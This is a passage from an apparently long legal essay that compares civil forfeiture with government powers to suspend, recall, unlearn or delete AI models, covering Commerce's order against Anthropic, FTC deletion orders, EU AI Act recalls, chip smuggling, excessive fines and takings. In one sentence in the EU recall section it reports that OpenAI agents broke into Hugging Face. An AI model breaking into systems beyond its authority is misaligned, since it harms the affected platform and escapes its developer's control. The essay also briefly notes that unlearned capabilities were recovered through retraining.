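| What the owner learns | Detailed facts, once the government sues | A four-page memo, after Anthropic sued | No published evidence |
| Who has to start a court case | The government, if the owner files a claim | Anthropic | Anthropic, if it wanted a ruling |
| Who has to persuade the judge | The government on the link to crime; the owner on innocence | Mainly Anthropic; the government on whether it would have acted without the criticism | Probably Anthropic |
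| What the government gains | The car or its value | Freedom from a supplier it distrusted | Control over who could use the models |

The government did not take ownership of Claude, Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and Anthropic kept the weights throughout. No agency's budget grew because of either action. The designation was also partly a customer's decision to stop buying, which has no equivalent when police take a car. Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic at all was the part most like a seizure, since it affected business unrelated to the military.

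Anthropic nonetheless had fewer procedural rights than Starling. The forfeiture statute required the government to sue or return her money by a deadline, and at a trial the government would have had to prove its case. Commerce had no such deadline in June. Anthropic instead had money, excellent lawyers and a product that the government wanted to use.

If Commerce issues another order like the one in June, a judge will first have to decide whether Congress gave it the power. It is not obvious that letting a foreigner type questions into a model is an export, or that a way to find weaknesses in websites is connected with weapons of mass destruction. Mark and Scher point out that courts now expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. They conclude that no agency yet has a general power to restrict frontier models. The government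 could answer that it was using a specific power over exports, and judges often defer to officials on national security.

If Commerce does have the power, the outcome would depend on the facts that *Mathews* makes relevant. A company with millions of paying customers has more to lose than one asking to release something new. The government would need evidence that harm was likely within days and a reason a narrower order, such as one blocking the particular jailbreak, would not have been enough. If the judge also accepted that part of the model was speech, the government might have to prove its case promptly or let people use the model.

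The judge would also have to decide how much evidence the government could keep secret. The government must already notify any company or group it labels a threat to national security, disclose the unclassified material it relies on, and let the company or group reply at least in writing, unless it can show a particular need for haste. In August the D.C. Circuit applied this rule to Hesai, a Chinese company that the Pentagon had listed as a military company. Lin cited that decision nine days later and found no principled reason to give Anthropic less protection.

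## Taking back a model or capability already held

A rule that blocks a release stops a developer from doing something new. Forfeiture takes something a person already has, so its nearest match in AI is an order to withdraw, restrict or delete a model that people are already using. Such an order could take several forms, listed here roughly from mildest to most severe:

| Order | What the developer loses | Can officials undo a mistake? |
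|---|---|---|
| Suspended access | Some or all use of the model for a time | Yes, by lifting the order |
| Recall | Its customers, until it fixes the model or for good | Partly, since customers may have moved elsewhere |
| Removal of a capability | One skill, and often some related ones | Yes, if the developer kept the old weights |
| Deletion of weights | The model itself | Only if the developer trains it again |
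| Seizure of chips | The hardware for training or running models | Yes, if the government still has the chips |

The ranking is only approximate, because losing one crate of chips would hurt a large company much less than losing its best model. The June order against Anthropic was in effect a suspension. Amodei wants the government to be able to reverse a release, which would require only the measures in the first two rows. He adds that AI may soon resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes, and that more aggressive measures might then be necessary.

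### Removing one capability

If officials are concerned about only one capability, they may not need to withdraw the whole model. The developer can filter requests or retrain the model to unlearn that capability.

In 2024 Nathaniel Li and colleagues tried this on Zephyr, a small model with public weights. They retrained it so that text about dangerous biology produced noise inside the model, while its processing of ordinary text stayed almost the same. Its score on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology fell from 64 percent to 31 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent. Its score on a general knowledge test fell by only one point. Later that year Jakub Łucki and colleagues retrained the altered model on ten unrelated examples and recovered most of the capability it had appeared to lose.

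Unlearning is therefore more useful for a model that customers reach only through its developer's servers, since those customers usually can't retrain it freely. It also suits some skills better than others. For example, removing a model's ability to find security flaws stops it from helping both attackers and the people who fix those flaws.

An order to remove a capability would also need a test for whether the developer had complied. A regulator could give an evaluator two weeks and $100,000 to restore the capability, and accept the removal if the evaluator failed. The developer would then know what it had to show, although passing the test would not prove the capability was gone.

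### The FTC's deletion orders

Since 2019, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, has ordered companies to delete models, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. It has done so because of how the companies got or used people's data, not because a model might cause a catastrophe. The law firm Mintz (2024) quotes then-commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, who argued that companies that collect data illegally should not profit from the data or from any algorithm they develop with it.

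The first such order was against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, according to Student Privacy Compass' *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*. The company was bankrupt and never answered the complaint, so the FTC treated the allegations as true and the company lost by default, as most property owners do in civil forfeiture cases.

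The next case was against Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had turned on face recognition for most users without asking, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. It had also combined millions of faces from users' photos with public images to develop face recognition, some of which it sold to businesses. Everalbum settled in January 2021 and had to delete the photos and any models it had developed from them "in whole or in part" (settlement quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2021). Commissioner Rohit Chopra said the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception", according to World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement*.

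The case settled without anyone having to prove the deception. The FTC can issue a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law, a standard close to the probable cause that police need to seize cash. The commissioners finalized the settlement in May 2021. The order probably harmed Everalbum less than it might have, since the company had shut the app the previous August. Its face-recognition business, Paravision, was still operating, as the law firm Weil (2021) noted.

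The same thing happened in the two best-known cases that followed. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled charges that they had collected data from children as young as eight without their parents' permission. They paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy any algorithms derived from the data, according to the FTC. The two sides agreed on the order before a federal court approved it. A Kurbo executive told Nutrition Insight that the settlement was not an admission of wrongdoing (*Weight watching for children*, 2022).

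In 2023 the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face recognition carelessly to identify suspected shoplifters. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on the technology but disagreed with the allegations, according to WHYY's *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years*. The FTC says the company also had to delete the images and any algorithms built from them, and tell outside firms to do the same.

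So the FTC did not have to persuade a judge after a trial in any of these cases. Companies have lawyers, which makes their settlements better evidence of wrongdoing than an owner's failure to contest the forfeiture of $1,263. But a company may settle because defending an old model would cost more than the model is worth.

A company can lose a capability through a settlement without the agency having to prove its case. In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of offering a tool that could produce fake reviews, and Rytr agreed not to sell such a tool for 20 years. The FTC, under new leadership, set the order aside in December 2025, after Rytr had gone a year without the capability. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the agency concluded that the complaint had "failed to satisfy the legal requirements" and that the order burdened innovation, contrary to the Trump administration's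 AI policy. Mondaq reports that there was no evidence that anyone had published a false review written with the tool.

By January 2025 the FTC had brought "multiple actions requiring deletion of algorithmic work product", according to its *Programmatic Advances in the Bureau of Consumer Protection* (2025). It has since become more reluctant to require deletion. In March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador said that people see such deletions as "the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, 2026). The same day, the FTC settled with the dating site OkCupid over photos the site had given to the AI company Clarifai in 2014. Neither that settlement nor the FTC's $10 million settlement with Disney over children's data required deletion.

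Clarifai deleted the 3 million photos anyway, along with the models it had trained on them. According to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), the company certified to the FTC that the data was gone and told a member of Congress that the models were too, but did not answer questions about how many models there had been. Police can see whether a seized car is in their yard, but a regulator that orders a deletion usually has to take the company's word that no copy remains.

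### When deleting a whole model goes too far

A company that deletes only the data may keep most of what it gained. In *Algorithmic Destruction* (2022), the law professor Tiffany Li describes the "algorithmic shadow" that data leaves in a model after the data is erased. The case for deleting the model as well is strong when the company built it almost entirely from data it had no right to use.

The case for deleting a model is much weaker when only a small part of its training data is tainted. The law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend argues in *The Deletion Remedy* (2025) that the FTC's deletion remedy can be grossly disproportionate, because it destroys a model however little the tainted data contributed. He proposes that judges consider how culpable the company was, how much each side would suffer, and whether a narrower remedy would work.

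Suppose a company spends $50 million training a model on 3 billion images, 3 million of which it took without permission. An order worded like Everalbum's would destroy the whole model over 0.1 percent of its data. That percentage is a poor measure of what the company gained, since those 3 million images might be its only clear photographs of older faces, and the model might be unsellable without them. The company could test this by training two small models, one with the photographs and one without. Since the company has the data and the computers, it seems fair to make it show that a cheaper remedy would remove its gain.

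*AI Model Disgorgement* (2024), by Alessandro Achille, Michael Kearns and colleagues, surveys some cheaper remedies. For example, a developer can split its data into 20 parts, train a separate model on each and combine their answers. If all the tainted data is in one part, the developer only has to retrain the model for that part. But the combined model may perform worse than a single one, and the developer has to choose this design before anyone complains.

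Deleting a dangerous model is meant to prevent harm, so it should be judged by how much it reduces risk rather than by how much the company gained. If the fear is that someone will steal the weights and make a weapon, the question is whether deletion reduces that risk much more than moving the weights to a secure computer would. Deletion can also destroy evidence. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) recommends that California make developers keep evidence of an incident for five years, and investigators would often want that evidence to include the model.

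### The European Commission's power of recall

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 93 it may request that a company restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not appear to have recalled a model yet.

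The Act is vague about what the Commission must show to have a model recalled. Before it requests measures to reduce a systemic risk, it must have evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 sets no such test for a recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably expect at least as much evidence for a recall, the harsher measure, because EU law generally requires officials to act proportionately.

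The procedure is clearer. The Act gives developers the same rights as other manufacturers under EU product law, including written reasons and normally at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts. Officials can shorten this period in an emergency. They can also accept a developer's promise to fix the problem and make that promise binding. Anthropic had none of these guarantees in June.

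The power has gaps. The Act defines "recall" and "withdrawal" for AI systems, meaning products built around a model, but does not specify exactly what they mean for the model itself. The Institute for Law & AI finds the same problem in the Act's definition of a serious incident. It adds that the rules essentially cover models a company has placed on the EU market, and that it is less certain whether they cover internal models. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July ran mainly on a model that OpenAI never intended to release. A recall would not have helped, because no customers had the model.

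### Smuggled chips and the 1890 burden

Chips are the part of AI most like the ships and cargo that Congress designed forfeiture for. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful chips, particularly to China, and people smuggle them.

Two of the Reform Act's exemptions can cover chips. The customs title lets the government take merchandise that someone exports or tries to export illegally, and the 1917 provision on arms exports also covers "other articles". Another customs rule applies section 1615 to most property that customs officers seize, so once the government shows probable cause to forfeit a crate of chips stopped at a port, the owner must prove that the shipment was lawful.

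Some seizures follow different rules. Commerce Department agents can seize goods under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which is not on the list of exemptions. That law uses the ordinary civil procedures and requires the government to return the goods if it never finds the owner guilty of a civil or criminal violation. Much of the money that smugglers earn also falls under the ordinary forfeiture statute. Who has to prove the case can therefore depend on which agency seizes the goods.

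In December 2025 prosecutors in Texas announced the results of an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty to smuggling. According to the prosecutors, they and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Workers in American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, Sandkyan. Investigators seized more than $50 million in chips and cash.

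Hsu's guilty plea allows the government to take his property through the criminal case, so the reversed burden may never matter to him. It would matter more to an owner who has not been charged, such as a buyer abroad who says a crate of chips was going to a lawful customer. American law can make the owner of a chip prove that it should not be forfeited, but the developer of a model trained on thousands of those chips has no similar duty to prove that the model is safe.

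### Timbs, Jouppi and excessive fines

Even when the government proves its case, the Constitution's ban on excessive fines may limit what it can take. Tyson Timbs pleaded guilty to selling heroin to an undercover officer, and Indiana tried to take the $42,000 Land Rover he had used, though the maximum fine for his crime was $10,000. In *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the ban applies to states as well as the federal government. Gray (2025) points out in *Life, Liberty, and the Property* that the Court did not define "excessive" or decide whether an owner's wealth matters. Indiana's courts later let Timbs keep the car after weighing how harsh the loss was, how serious the offence was and how much he was to blame.

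The Court is now considering a harder case. In 2012 Alaska state troopers found 72 cans of beer in a passenger's luggage as the pilot Ken Jouppi prepared to fly her to Beaver, a village that bans alcohol. A court sentenced him to three days in jail, and the state also sought his plane. The plane was worth $95,000, nine and a half times the maximum fine, according to Riker Danzig's *The U.S. Supreme Court Will Decide How Courts Measure an Excessive Fine*. Alaska's highest court assumed Jouppi knew about only one six-pack but upheld the forfeiture, reasoning that even that much illegal beer causes grave harm.

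The Supreme Court agreed in July 2026 to decide whether judges should look at what the particular defendant did or at the offence "purely in the abstract" (Jones Day, 2026). It heard the case on December 1. Somin (2026) writes in *Thoughts on Today's Supreme Court Excessive Fines Clause Oral Argument* that Alaska's lawyer conceded that the forfeiture is a fine, but that the state and the federal government argued that taking the tool used in a crime is almost never excessive. Somin, a law professor who supports the petitioner, Jouppi, thinks this would lead to absurd results. Totenberg (2026) reported in *Supreme Court justices seem split over fine for a beer-carrying plane* that the justices seemed divided. The U.S. Supreme Court docket for *Kenneth J. Jouppi, Petitioner v. Alaska* (2025) listed no decision in the days after the argument.

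A ruling for Alaska would help any legislature that wanted severe penalties for AI companies. Suppose a state could take a $200 million model from a developer that reported an incident two days late, when the maximum fine was $1 million. Failing to report a dangerous incident is a grave offence in the abstract, but this developer would lose 200 times the maximum fine for filing a form late. A state could also call almost any model a tool of crime, because a few among millions of users will always be criminals.

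The ban on excessive fines may not cover most orders against models. A fine is a payment to the government, in money or property, that serves at least partly as punishment. When a developer deletes a model, the government receives nothing, and an order to withdraw a model for public safety may not be a punishment. Seized chips fit the definition much better. The Supreme Court has also never decided whether the ban protects companies.

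### Whether the government has to pay

The Constitution's Takings Clause requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026), by a law student who used to research AI policy, discusses how this could affect AI companies. It focuses on laws that make developers disclose secrets, but much of the reasoning also applies to orders against models.

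Model weights can be trade secrets, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property. A rule that wipes out all of a property's economic value can automatically count as a taking. Otherwise, judges weigh how much value the owner lost, whether the rule upset reasonable investment expectations, and how closely it resembles a forced sale to the government.

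If the government suspends a model for two weeks, its developer would probably get no compensation under this test, because it keeps the weights and most of their value. Deletion looks more like a total loss, but some judges think the automatic rule applies only to land, and the Court has warned owners of other property that new regulation might make their property worthless. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), Kansas had banned alcohol, which cut the value of Peter Mugler's brewery to about a quarter of what it had been. The Court held that the state owed him nothing, because it had stopped a harmful use of the property rather than taken the brewery for itself.

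*Bennis* adds another obstacle because the Court said the government need not pay for property it has lawfully acquired through forfeiture. A developer would have a much better claim if officials copied its weights and used them. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court required the government to pay for raisins it made farmers hand over, so the duty to pay is not limited to land.

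Legislators could still compensate companies for mistaken suspensions. If a model earns $10 million a day and a judge finds after 18 days that officials had no good reason to suspend it, the government would owe $180 million. Officials would be more careful if that money came out of their agency's budget, but they might also hesitate in a real emergency. Paying from general funds would be safer. Musser recommends giving companies a way to claim compensation, such as arbitration, partly because a court would then be less likely to strike down the whole law.

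### Customers who built on the model

When a government withdraws a model, people who did nothing wrong lose the use of it. A hospital may have built its appointment system on the model, or a small company may have built its only product on it. Their position is like that of Tina Bennis, who lost her share of a car because of what her husband did in it.

A customer who loses access to a model has a weaker legal position than Bennis did. She was a part-owner of the car, while a customer usually has only a contract, which may let the developer withdraw the model at any time. A hospital that loses access to a model keeps its records and its own software. The closest thing to lost property is a customised version of the model, which a customer may have spent months training with its own data. That version generally runs on the developer's servers and is useless without the original.

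An innocent-owner defence would also make little sense here. Giving a car back to an innocent wife does not return it to her husband, as long as she keeps him from using it. But even if the hospital is innocent, somebody else can use the same model to design a weapon. Almost all of a popular model's customers are innocent, so a defence that kept the model available for all of them would defeat nearly every recall.

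Customers need time and, in some cases, an exemption. A judge could let vetted hospitals keep a model for 60 days while the developer closed it to everyone else. The Pentagon allowed itself up to six months to stop using Claude, but Anthropic's customers got no such period in June.

Companies that acquire tainted data or models are closer to owners in forfeiture. Under federal forfeiture law, people who acquire property after a crime must generally have paid for it without reasonable cause for suspicion. The FTC never accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, but it is not clear that the company would pass this test. Its founder had asked OkCupid for the photos when some OkCupid executives were investors in Clarifai. Clarifai deleted its models without a hearing, so the question was never decided.

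### Weights that nobody can recall

All of these orders work only if someone controls the model. In February 2023 Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model. About a week later someone posted them online for anyone to download. Meta sent takedown notices to websites that hosted copies but could not remove the copies on people's own computers. A developer that deliberately publishes its weights gives up control in the same way, usually to many more people.

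A court could still forbid companies from hosting or selling a published model, which would keep it out of most businesses. That order would do little to stop a criminal who already had the file. Retraining the model to remove a skill would not help either, because the old version would still be in circulation.

As a rough illustration, suppose a dangerous model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of causing a catastrophe. If the developer hosts the model and officials discover the danger and withdraw it after two months, the total chance of a catastrophe is about 0.2 percent. If the developer publishes the weights and people use them for five years, it is about 5.8 percent, or 29 times as high. An official who thought wrongly releasing the hosted model was 9 times as bad as wrongly blocking it should block it if the chance that it is dangerous is above 10 percent. The same official should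 block publication of the weights if that chance is above about 0.4 percent.

Real risks would not stay constant for five years. Better defences might make an old model harmless, and thieves can steal weights from a company that never meant to publish them. Published models also have benefits that the calculation leaves out. Outside researchers can study them closely, and no company or government can suddenly take them away from a hospital that uses them.

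Still, this is the strongest reason to settle the question of proof before release for some models but not others. If the developer hosts the model, the government can accept weak evidence of safety at first, watch how people use the model, and withdraw it later if necessary. Once the weights are public, later evidence is of little use, so a developer that wants to publish a very capable model should provide more evidence of safety beforehand. A law could require the developer to host the model for six months first, then let it publish the weights if no serious danger had appeared. A university group might not be able to afford six months of hosting, and would need public money or an exemption for weaker models.
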